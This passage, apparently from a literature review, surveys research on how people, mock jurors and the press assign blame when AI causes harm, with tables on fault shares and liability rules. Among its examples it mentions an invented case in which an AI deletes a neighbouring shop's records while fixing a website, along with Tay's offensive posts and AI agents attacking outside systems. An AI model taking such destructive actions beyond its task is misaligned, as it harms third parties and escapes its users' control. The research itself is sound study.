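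*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed machines slightly more than humans for the same driving mistakes. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, each person read several stories about crashes involving only one driver, which was always a human for some participants and always a machine for others. Participants also assigned less blame when the situation was more difficult. In the second study, the average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones.

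Participants thought a mistake somewhat more likely when a machine was driving. This counts against one explanation Franklin and colleagues considered, that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. People may still hold machines to a higher standard while expecting less of them, but the researchers had no data that could test this.

### Unfairness, harm and payment

Experiments outside driving suggest that people do not judge every party by the same considerations. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) asked participants to rate an AI system, its developer and its "user". The user in these stories is an organisation that applies the AI to other people, so it is a deployer rather than someone like Henry Brown.

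In the first study, a technology firm's AI rejects a job applicant called Taylor. Depending on the version, the AI gives no reason, says that she lacks experience, or says that it rejected her because she is a woman. The sexist reason increased blame for the developer and the firm but not for the AI. Citing her lack of experience did not change blame for anyone, which is some evidence against the hope that AI systems that explain themselves will make it easier to hold people responsible.

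In the second study, a hospital's AI classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient although she has symptoms of a heart attack. She waits eight hours, and then either a doctor treats her or she dies. Her death increased blame most for the hospital, while a sexist reason for the classification increased it most for the developer. Both had at most a small effect on blame for the AI.

This seems at odds with the book *How Humans Judge Machines*, in which César Hidalgo and colleagues conclude from dozens of experiments that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The results may differ because the book compares reactions to a human's action with reactions to a machine's, while participants who read about Taylor's death could instead blame a hospital that had put the machine in charge of its emergency patients.

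How much participants blamed the AI depended most on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Participants who thought so blamed it about as much as the developer and the deployer. An average rating can therefore combine two very different opinions. If half the participants give the AI 90 and the other half give it 0 because they think software cannot be at fault, the average is 45, although nobody thinks the AI deserves moderate blame.

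People's expectations about who should pay may not match their ratings of blame. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and two colleagues asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in damages in 37 scenarios from Hidalgo's book. Participants expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. The amounts varied greatly between scenarios and depended partly on how morally wrong the action seemed and whether it had a victim. In the bank story, people blamed a user who ordered the crime more than the developer. They might well still want the developer to pay most, since a company usually has more money than a customer.

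### Why the results conflict

Experiments have variously found that people blame AI more than humans, less than humans, or about the same. Differences in what each party did and how the researchers measured blame explain much of this apparent conflict.

Acting last has a limited effect on blame. Brown's AI carried out the theft in both versions of the second study, but people blamed it more than Brown only when it had chosen the crime. When both drivers of a car made mistakes, the one with the last chance to prevent the death usually received about the same blame as the other. The order of actions may matter more when the parties are similar and act freely, which would explain why people blamed the agentic tool more than the language model that directed it.

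Breaking a rule affects blame much more than whether the driver is a human or a machine. In the first driving study, when only one of the two drivers made a mistake, that driver received about 64 points more blame than the other. Whether the driver was a human or a machine made a difference of about 2 points. Participants will therefore tend to blame the AI more in experiments where it commits a crime after an innocent request, and the person more in experiments where the person ignores a duty to supervise.

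Studies differ on whether people blame machines more than humans for the same mistake. Franklin and colleagues found more blame for machines than for humans who drove alone. In the second study by Awad and colleagues, a human driving alone and a fully automated car each received a blame rating of 76 for failing to swerve. The two teams used different stories, and such small differences may depend on the details of the crash.

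The rating scale also affects the result. *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024) asked university students to rate how responsible operators, developers and AI systems were for failures of automation. The ratings added up to more than 100%, which Schoenherr and Thomson took as a sign that the students were not being wholly rational. That seems too harsh if responsibility means blame. Two people who rob a bank together can each be fully to blame, and under the path model, people judge each person's conduct separately. Responsibility has to add up to 100% only if people are dividing a fixed amount, such as a bill.

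The bank story shows how much this choice can matter. When Brown ordered the hack, people gave him 87 and the AI 47. When the story also included the developer, they gave Brown 88, the AI 49 and the developer 78. Adding the developer barely changed Brown's rating, but his share of the total fell from 65% to 41%. The same answers could therefore support the claim that a developer's failure does not excuse the user, or the claim that it cuts the user's share of blame by more than a third. Ratings on separate scales are a poor guide to what courts will decide, because courts often have to divide legal fault into shares, as the mock jurors do in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

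### What people do with a developer's decision

When a story about AI harm mentions a bad decision by the developer, people take it into account in assigning blame. In the bank story, when the AI had chosen the crime, they gave the developer a blame rating of 82, significantly more than the 68 they gave the AI that committed it. In Luhmann's terms, they could treat the theft as the result of a risk that a company had taken with other people's money, though for the bank's customers it was a danger whichever party was responsible.

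The developer that had skipped proper tests received about as much blame (82) as the one that had seen the results and ignored them (78), even though people thought the first was less able to foresee the harm. This fits the path model, since a developer that could have run the tests had the capacity to find the problem. It counts somewhat against the idea that most people share Matthias's view of control. If they did, we would expect them to blame the developer less when the AI chose the crime by itself. But the two versions also differ in what Brown did, so comparing them is not a clean test of either point.

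In both versions, the developer had clearly done something wrong. Carro and Lagnado did not include a developer that had tested its system thoroughly, published the results and released it with a small remaining chance of harm. That case is more interesting for Luhmann's theory because the developer would have taken a risk without being careless. The experiment shows that people blame a negligent developer, but it does not show whether they would blame a careful one for deciding to release its system.

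Some participants think of the people behind an AI unprompted. When Lima and colleagues asked participants to explain how much they blamed the AI, 44% in the hiring study and 37% in the hospital study mentioned its developer or deployer. These participants blamed the AI less than the others did and, in the hospital study, blamed the developer and the hospital more. But Lima and colleagues did not assign them to think about the developer, so they may have mentioned it because they already believed that machines cannot be at fault.

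People also attribute decisions to those who had little to decide. Awad and colleagues asked about the person inside a fully automated car that failed to swerve. This person had no control over the driving but still received an average rating of 33. The researchers suggest that people may think a passenger accepts some responsibility by getting into the car. If so, the taxi passenger in the earlier example would probably get a little blame for the pedestrian's broken leg, even though he could not have prevented it.

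These experiments mostly vary what the parties did, so they provide little evidence about framing. The study that split the AI into two parts comes closer to testing it. Brown made the same request and the bank suffered the same loss, but participants who read a more detailed description of the AI blamed him much less, though the two descriptions came from separate studies.

### From invented stories to real incidents

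Researchers state the facts in a vignette, and Carro and Lagnado spelled out what each party had contributed so that participants would not doubt it. After a real theft, Brown might deny having ordered it, the developer insist that its tests were adequate, and the public wait months for the evidence. If Alicke is right, people's feelings about the parties should matter more in such a case, because they have more room to interpret the evidence as they please.

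People also risk nothing by blaming someone in an online questionnaire. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the path model, emphasises that blaming someone in public can harm the critic as well as the accused, and that communities therefore expect people to justify it. A participant who gives a developer a blame rating of 82 does not have to defend it to anyone, unlike an employee who blames her own company's AI supplier at a meeting. The experiments also don't show whether a participant who blames a developer would stop using its products or vote for stricter rules.

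In *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2023) used tweets instead of a questionnaire. The tweets were about well-known incidents, including fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars, an algorithm that predicted British pupils' exam grades, and an Amazon hiring tool biased against women. Of the 563 tweets that assigned responsibility, 32% named the algorithm, 14% the government, 13% a company, 8% a developer and 6% a user. The sample included tweets about road accidents and university admission scandals that did not involve AI, which probably lowered the figure for algorithms. People who tweet about a scandal are also not typical of the public.

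The tweets support the finding that people are willing to blame software. Twitter users also named the council that licensed the taxis, but none of the vignette experiments asked participants to rate a government.

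## Experiments with mock jurors

In most vignette experiments, participants rate each party's blame separately, so they can give the user, the developer and the AI 90 points each. American jurors who divide fault in a civil case must make the shares add up to 100%, and they can't give the AI a share, because the law does not treat software as a person that can owe money. Researchers study this situation with mock jurors, who read an invented case and answer questions like those a court would ask a real jury. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026), reported how mock jurors reassign the AI's share of the fault when they have to give it to someone else.

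### Four cases and three rounds

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four cases. In every case, the victim loses $100,000 and sues both a person who used an AI system and the company that built and deployed it. Neither defendant meant any harm.

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and posts recordings of her crying that she has been kidnapped. A scammer plays one to her husband, who sends the money without calling her.
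- **Weight-loss plan:** A man passes an AI's diet plan on to a friend and suggests adding a weekly fast. The friend has a kidney condition, ignores the plan's advice to see a doctor, and damages his kidneys by fasting.
- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system for comments. The company trains its AI on uploads unless users opt out, strangers later retrieve long passages, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
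- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, which shares a server with a neighbour's shop. The AI frees up space by deleting the shop's records. The shopkeeper had ignored two emails recommending backups.

Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault. An action counts as fault if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and people could have foreseen that kind of harm. In round one, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Before round two, they learned that the AI could not bear fault, then divided it again among the other three. In round three, they also learned how the law converts fault into money, and an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

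### Where the AI's share went

In round one, 36% of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. They did so more often for the leaked manuscript (40%) and the lost data (37%), where the company's AI had contributed to the harm, than for the fake kidnapping (16%) and the weight-loss plan (10%). People who thought everyday AI systems can plan or feel assigned the AI hardly any more fault than others did, so blaming an AI doesn't seem to depend much on believing it has a mind.

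In round one, three participants each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In round two, each handled the AI's 15% in a different way. The table shows what their answers would mean for the novelist if his share of the fault reduces his compensation and each defendant pays only for its own share.

| What happened to the AI's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User | Compensation if both defendants can pay | Compensation if the user has no money |
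|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer absorbed it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| All three shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| It went to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for a shift of the AI's fault to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure it in two ways, where *a* is the AI's share in round one:

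- absolute leakage = increase in victim's share + increase in user's share = *a* − increase in deployer's share
- proportional leakage = (victim's new share − victim's rescaled share) + (user's new share − user's rescaled share), where a rescaled share = 100 × old share / (100 − *a*)

For the third participant, absolute leakage is 15 + 10 = 25 points. This is more than the AI's original 15 points because the deployer's share also fell by 10. Rescaling alone would have given the victim 11.8% and the user 41.2%, so proportional leakage is 13.2 + 3.8 = 17 points. For the participant who increased all three shares in proportion, absolute leakage is 8 points and proportional leakage is zero apart from rounding.

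Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 usable answers. In 71 of those 97 (73%), the victim's or the user's share then rose by more than a small margin for rounding. Only the user's share rose in 31 answers, only the victim's in 23, and both in 17. The proportional measure shows leakage in 26 of 95 answers (27%). It leaves out two answers that had given the AI all the fault, because the other parties' shares were zero and could not be rescaled.

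In the 73% figure, leakage means anything the deployer did not absorb, so the figure's importance depends on whether the deployer should absorb the AI's fault. One argument that it should is that an employer answers for an employee's mistakes, however independently the employee acted. Another is that a company can insure against the harm its products cause and spread the cost among its customers. An argument against is that American courts that redistribute a bankrupt defendant's share usually do so in proportion to the remaining shares. But a bankrupt defendant was a separate wrongdoer, while the AI is the deployer's own product. In the case of the leaked manuscript, the company chose to train its AI on uploads, so it seems right that it should absorb the AI's share. The data loss case is less clear, because the restaurant owner gave the AI a password and a job to do and so resembles an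 employer too.

This dispute doesn't affect the 27% figure, but the figure has other weaknesses. No group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some participants may have changed their minds about the case. The 26 answers are also only about 7% of the usable answers. Finally, jurors in a real trial would not have completed round one, so researchers would need a comparison group that starts with round two to find out whether thinking about the AI's fault changes the final shares.

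### Liability cliffs

Under some legal rules, compensation jumps when a party's share of the fault crosses a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues call these jumps liability cliffs, and they tested four:

- **Contributory negligence:** a victim with any fault at all gets nothing.
- **50% bar:** a victim with half the fault or more gets nothing. KevinMD's *Why juries struggle with medical malpractice cases* (2026) describes the family of a man who died of an opioid overdose, who received nothing because his share exceeded 50%.
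- **Joint and several liability:** the victim can collect everything he is owed from any defendant with some fault, including the other defendant's share.
- **Joint and several liability with a 51% threshold:** the victim can do this only with a defendant who has at least 51% of the fault.

The next table applies these rules to the leaked manuscript, again supposing that the user has no money.

| Rule | Deployer absorbs the AI's 15% | All shares grow in proportion | It goes to the victim and the user |
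|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% bar | $55,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $88,000 | $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability, 51% threshold | $90,000 | $47,000 | $30,000 |

Leakage costs the novelist most under the 51% threshold. If the deployer takes on the AI's fault, the deployer's share is high enough for the novelist to collect all $90,000 from it. If the fault leaks, he loses $60,000.

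Jurors who know about a cliff might change their findings to help the victim. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues told about two-thirds of participants about one of the four rules before round three. They told the others only about the gradual rules, under which compensation changes in step with fault. After learning about a cliff, participants moved a share across it in 10 of 258 answers (3.9%), and nine of these changes helped the victim. Participants in the comparison group moved a share across a cliff they had not been told about in 3 of 131 answers (2.3%). None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone. Together, they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the cliff by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

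Some of the changes look deliberate. In the data-loss case, one participant lowered the shopkeeper's fault from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". Under the 50% bar, this raised the shopkeeper's compensation from nothing to $51,000. Another participant raised the AI company's share from 10% to 51% by assuming that the company had led the editor to think his upload was safe, which was not stated in the case. Participants who crossed a threshold and explained why tended to offer new arguments about the facts instead of mentioning the rule. Alicke's theory would predict this, but the researchers had also promised a bonus for the most persuasive explanations, which gave participants another reason to think of new arguments.

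The experiment may understate how often real jurors would do this. Only 23% of the relevant answers put the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, the range in which the researchers expected contributory negligence to tempt people. Participants also did not know whether the user could pay, so they had little reason to make the deployer jointly liable, whereas real jurors may guess that a technology company is richer than an editor. Eli Best and John Donohue's 2012 study of real verdicts found that juries were less likely to give victims more than half the fault in states where doing so barred compensation. But the study compared different states, so it could not show that the rule caused the difference.

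### A proposed exception for generative AI

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that American states adopt joint and several liability for companies and people who cause unintended harm by carelessly deploying or using generative AI. They argue that users often have less money than deployers, so victims lose compensation when blame shifts to the user. They also think juries are unlikely to invent fault for an innocent company to get the victim paid, since participants rarely crossed the cliffs.

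The exception would help with only some of the leakage. If the AI's fault leaks to the victim, he still loses that part of his compensation. The exception also would not help if jurors find the deployer blameless. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data and said the company deserved no separate blame because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". If that participant then moved the 65% to the restaurant owner and the shopkeeper, the company would pay nothing even under the exception.

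In other cases, the exception would make the deployer pay too much. Suppose blame leaks as in the third row of the first table and the editor has no money. The company would pay $75,000 under the exception, but only $55,000 if it absorbed all of the AI's fault and paid just its own share. The extra $20,000 makes up for the editor's lack of funds, which has nothing to do with AI. The novelist would still receive $15,000 less than he would have without leakage.

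A more direct remedy would be to tell jurors to treat the AI's conduct as the deployer's. This would protect victims as well as users. Nguyen and colleagues did not test such an instruction, but at least one participant treated the AI's conduct this way without prompting.

Other critics oppose special rules for a single technology. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) criticized such rules in a state bill as premature and unnecessary for safety. A defender of the exception could reply that jurors assign fault to an AI itself, which they would be unlikely to do with a brake cable. But the experiment did not include a case without AI, so it can't show that leakage is specific to AI. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the exception could be costly for small developers and slow their work, but think stronger incentives for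 safety would justify this.

If a small AI developer goes bankrupt, a careless clinic that used its product might also have to cover the developer's share. The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, wants more protection for users. It called in November 2026 for laws that shield doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). The two proposals are compatible in principle, because only careless users would have to cover a developer's share. In practice, juries would often decide which doctors had been careless.

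### Doctors who overrule an AI

Mock-jury studies of medical AI usually have only one defendant, the doctor, so participants can't assign fault to a hospital or a developer. They test whether the AI's advice changes how participants judge the doctor.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI recommends either standard or nonstandard treatment, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Legal scholars had argued that following nonstandard advice would increase a doctor's liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed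 medical experts.

In their scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer gets worse because of the chemotherapy dose her doctor chose. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings. The paper prints the physicians' average as 60.07, an obvious misprint for 6.07.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor's response | 1,202 American laypeople | 1,358 German laypeople | 248 German physicians |
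|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A doctor who rejects a standard recommendation departs from both the AI's advice and normal practice, and all three groups rated this doctor lowest. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the doctor could follow either the AI or normal practice, and the choice made little difference to the ratings. On average across the rows, following the AI raised the doctor's rating by about 0.4 points among American laypeople, 0.2 among German laypeople and 0.5 among the physicians. Giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, though the figure for the physicians could be due to chance. Following the AI therefore protected the doctor somewhat, even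 though its advice had turned out badly.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The evidence for this is weaker for the German physicians than for the laypeople. The data are compatible with the physicians rating a doctor who accepted nonstandard advice up to 0.67 points higher than one who rejected it, which would be substantial on this scale. All the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so the ratings do not show how many doctors would have lost their cases.

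In a 2025 study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, more than 1,300 people gave something closer to a verdict on radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for a missed brain bleed. When the case did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That rose to nearly 75% when an AI had found the bleed, and fell to 50% when the AI had missed it too. If participants in that last case also learned how often the AI wrongly declares a scan clear, only a third sided with the patient.

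If an AI detects the bleed, the radiologist's mistake looks more like a decision, because he saw a warning and chose to disregard it rather than just overlooking something. The mistake also looks easier to avoid, so the path model would also predict more blame.

Bernstein and his colleagues then tested whether the order of work matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. Of the participants told that he looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 53% (74 of 140) of those told that he had also examined it beforehand without the AI. His error and the patient's brain damage were the same in both versions. Participants may have given him credit for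 the extra work or for forming his own opinion first. Reading every scan twice takes time, however, and a hospital might do so to protect its doctors in court, whether or not it helps patients.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI. A radiologist who thinks the AI has raised a false alarm may order another scan anyway, putting the patient through further tests.

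### Differences from a real trial

None of these participants discussed the case with other jurors, which could change the outcome considerably. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, participants gave the AI some fault in a quarter of their answers. If one juror in four does this in a real case, about 97% of randomly chosen juries of twelve will include at least one juror who does. The others might persuade her that the company should answer for its product, or she might persuade them that the company is less at fault because the AI acted by itself.

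Participants also heard no lawyers or witnesses. In a real trial over the lost data, the company's lawyers would have good reason to emphasise the shopkeeper's missing backups.

The sample was small and unusual. Participants needed a university degree and had to pass a test on the meaning of legal fault, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Only 74 people gave the AI any fault. From sampling error alone, the true rate of proportional leakage among such people could be from about 18% to 36%. The medical experiments were mostly larger, but Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their American recruits for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

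A much larger experiment in South Korea may show whether people judge differently when they think in legal terms. Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, asked 6,200 people to act as judges in traffic accidents, including some where a fully autonomous car hits a pedestrian at night. Participants divided the fault and set damages for pain and suffering. For 2,000 of them, the researchers replaced legal terms such as "comparative negligence" with everyday language about responsibility. If this group divides the fault differently from the rest, ordinary ratings of blame are a poor guide to verdicts. But the researchers added this group later and did not show it the short video about the law that the others watched, so the wording may not fully explain any difference.

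## News coverage of AI harm, and tests of whether its wording matters

Most people learn about AI accidents from the news, where journalists choose which harms to report and which parties to name. Several teams have studied whom the press holds responsible and what companies and lawmakers do once a failure becomes public. Fewer have tested whether an article's wording changes whom readers blame.

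### Whom the press holds responsible

*Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021) is a content analysis of Austrian news about automation, robots, algorithms and AI from 1991 to 2018. In a content analysis, researchers record, or code, the same features of every article in a sample. Brantner and Saurwein drew 1,500 articles at random from the 45,034 that contained one of their keywords, and 1,176 of these had enough about the subject to code. An assistant did most of the coding. When Brantner independently coded 60 of the articles, the two agreed at least 93% of the time on every feature.

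They counted a responsibility claim whenever someone in an article held a party responsible for a problem, or called on a party to prevent or solve one. They found 296 claims in 161 articles. Risks were mentioned more often, in 39% of all articles, but 68% of the articles that mentioned a risk contained no responsibility claim. Claims became more common over time, appearing in one article in four by 2018. Claims appeared in 35% of articles about algorithms but only 7% of those about robots.

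| Party held responsible | Share of all 296 claims | Share of the 200 claims from speakers outside industry |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 44.6% | 33.0% |
| Politicians and government | 23.3% | 27.0% |
| Society | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Science and education | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| Individuals, such as users | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Journalists | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Courts | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Industry led partly because its own representatives made half of the claims about it, and more than half of those were about themselves. A carmaker's promise to make its robots safer counts as a claim, just as a critic's attack on the carmaker does, so these claims were not necessarily admissions of fault. Without industry speakers, industry's lead over politicians shrinks from 21 percentage points to 6. There is little sign that companies pushed responsibility onto users, since industry speakers named individuals in 7 of their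 96 claims, about as often as scientists did (6 of 91).

The coding had no category for the technology itself. A sentence such as "the algorithm discriminated against women" names no person or organisation, so it would not count as a responsibility claim. Some of the articles that mentioned a risk but held nobody responsible may have blamed the software.

Coverage of a single scandal can look different. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. Brantner and Saurwein describe a 2019 study by Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues, who found that international news media named Twitter users as responsible more than twice as often as Microsoft. The researchers also criticised journalists for adopting Microsoft's view that it bore no responsibility. In Luhmann's terms, this coverage presented Tay's behaviour as a danger that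 hostile users had created, although Microsoft had taken a risk by letting strangers influence what its chatbot wrote.

The Austrian data end four years before ChatGPT's release. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examines how *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* assign responsibility for creating and solving the ethical problems of generative AI, which produces text and images. Taken together, the two newspapers attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals. Studies of this kind usually count companies and governments as part of society, so the result suggests that journalists do not mainly blame users. It does not show whether they blame developers or legislators more.

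### Differences between countries and political camps

Douglas and Wildavsky's theory suggests that the press in different communities will pick out different dangers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared English-language news from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract 36,793 negative effects of AI from 12,385 articles and to sort each effect into one of the seven categories of the AI risk repository. The model's classifications agreed well with those the researchers had made by hand for 300 of the effects.

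Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 45% of South African articles but 25% of Israeli ones. Malicious use of AI appeared in 39% of Australian articles and 31% of American ones. An article could mention several kinds of harm. Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using a fact-checking website's ratings.

| Kind of harm | Articles in left-wing US outlets | Articles in right-wing US outlets |
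|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-wing ones, but they meant something different by it. Their articles complained that chatbots favoured the left and that content filters protected women more than men. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant Black woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Similarly, right-wing outlets feared that the government would use AI to suppress conservative opinion, while left-wing ones feared that it would spread far-right propaganda.

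This fits the idea that communities select dangers they can blame on their opponents. But the evidence consists of examples, because Allaham and colleagues counted kinds of harm, not the parties that articles accused. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-wing outlets. The researchers downloaded less than a fifth of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

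### What happens after a failure becomes public

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. They took the developer and deployer from the database's records and read each entry to classify the victims. In 39% of incidents, the victims included members of the public going about ordinary life, such as walking down a street or crossing a border. Users were among the victims in 35%.

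Since 2023 the database's editors have marked reports that contain a public response from the developer or deployer. They had marked 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues judged that only five were official statements that an organisation had made on its own initiative. One was a Microsoft executive's blog post about Tay, and another was a security company's report on a patrol robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. In these statements the organisations said they intended to learn from the failure, but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

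Other organisations commented only when a journalist or regulator asked, and often blamed someone else. Critics accused the magazine *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under the names of invented authors. Its publisher replied that an outside company had supplied the articles and given assurances that humans wrote them. In another case, a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was far less accurate in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could tailor the program to their own practice. The publisher and the developer both attributed the harm to another organisation's decision.

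Most of the reports that covered several responses to an incident described the reactions of victims, schools, police or lawmakers. In 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of female students had circulated among its pupils. Parents demanded action from the school, and the police opened an investigation. The state committed to drafting a law against such images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. The incident clearly helped put the subject on the agenda, but the federal bill already existed, so the incident cannot have shaped its contents.

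According to Richards and colleagues, the debate about deepfakes (fake images and recordings) focused almost entirely on punishing the people who make and share them, and largely ignored the social media companies that allow people to post them anonymously. Blaming individuals therefore affected what kind of law people asked for, even though the companies' decisions had also contributed to the harm.

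Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not make a response more likely. Their percentages imply that about 4% of incidents had a marked response when the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, compared with about 15% when both the developer and the deployer were unknown. But in the second group there was no known company to respond, and the marked reports recorded other people's reactions. The comparison therefore reflects where people protested more than which companies answered for their actions. Timing may also matter, because deepfakes make up 80% of the incidents in which both parties are unknown, and many of them may have occurred after the editors began marking responses.

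The database contains one apparent change in whom journalists blame. People often blame the drivers of partly automated cars, but some journalists blamed Tesla instead when its cars repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles while running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. One journalist asked why Tesla was allowed to sell a system it admitted was unfinished. A series of similar crashes draws attention to the decision to keep the system on the road, while a single crash can look like the result of one driver's inattention.

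### How a database inherits the selection of the news

These percentages describe the incidents in the database, not AI harm in general. An incident enters the database only if someone notices the harm and connects it with AI, a journalist finds it worth reporting, and someone submits the report, which is almost always in English. Journalists prefer surprising and controversial events. If a driverless taxi breaks a pedestrian's leg, the incident will probably be recorded, but a woman whose bank wrongly refuses her a mortgage may never find out that software was involved. The kind of harm Beck described is therefore especially likely to be missing.

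The people who submit reports also influence which ones are included. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of contributors had each submitted hundreds of reports. One of them said they stopped looking for reports about an incident when new articles contained nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. The number of reports about an incident is therefore a poor measure of public attention to it.

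A larger collection has the same problem if it also consists of news. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, combined 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database and two similar collections. They used a language model to extract the reported responses from one article per entry, then sorted the responses into 32 types. Only 288 of roughly 24,000 labels (1.2%) were for denial or avoidance.

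Companies may deny responsibility more often than the figures suggest. The label did not apply to a company that disputed particular claims while also correcting the problem. For the AI Incident Database, the researchers used the first report linked to each incident, which may have appeared before the company commented. The figures probably overstate the role of courts and regulators, because lawsuits and fines make news while companies seldom publicize repairs to their systems.

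Popchanovska and colleagues also discuss the communication scholar Timothy Coombs's theory that an organisation's response to a crisis depends on how much responsibility the public attributes to it. The organisation may deny the problem, make excuses, or apologise and offer compensation. If Coombs is right, how much the public blames a company could affect whether a victim gets money before any court hears the case. Researchers cannot test this with the incident collections, which record what companies did but not how much the public blamed them.

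### The argument against "the AI decided"

A journalist can write that "the AI rejected her application" or that "the firm used software to reject her application". Critics argue that the first version makes the AI look like the decision maker and so excuses the firm. AI companies faced a similar choice of words in 2026, when they had to describe their own agents' attacks on outside systems.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain how grammar might have this effect. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker who acts on purpose. They concede that grammar may only strengthen people's existing tendency to anthropomorphize, or attribute human qualities to things that are not human. In an experiment from the 1940s, people who watched an animation of moving triangles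 and circles described it as a story of pursuit and escape, although no text suggested this.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. A program labelled AI's role in each sentence that mentioned it, for instance whether AI was giving a warning or was the subject of one. After the release, coverage rose tenfold and linked AI more closely with danger, and journalists ascribed different human qualities to it. This kind of analysis can show how often news articles use wording that critics object to, but only an experiment can show whether the wording affects readers.

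### An experiment on wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran such an experiment with American adults who had no background in computer science. After excluding people who failed a reading test, they had 815 participants. Each read seven or eight pages taken from three published articles. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube.

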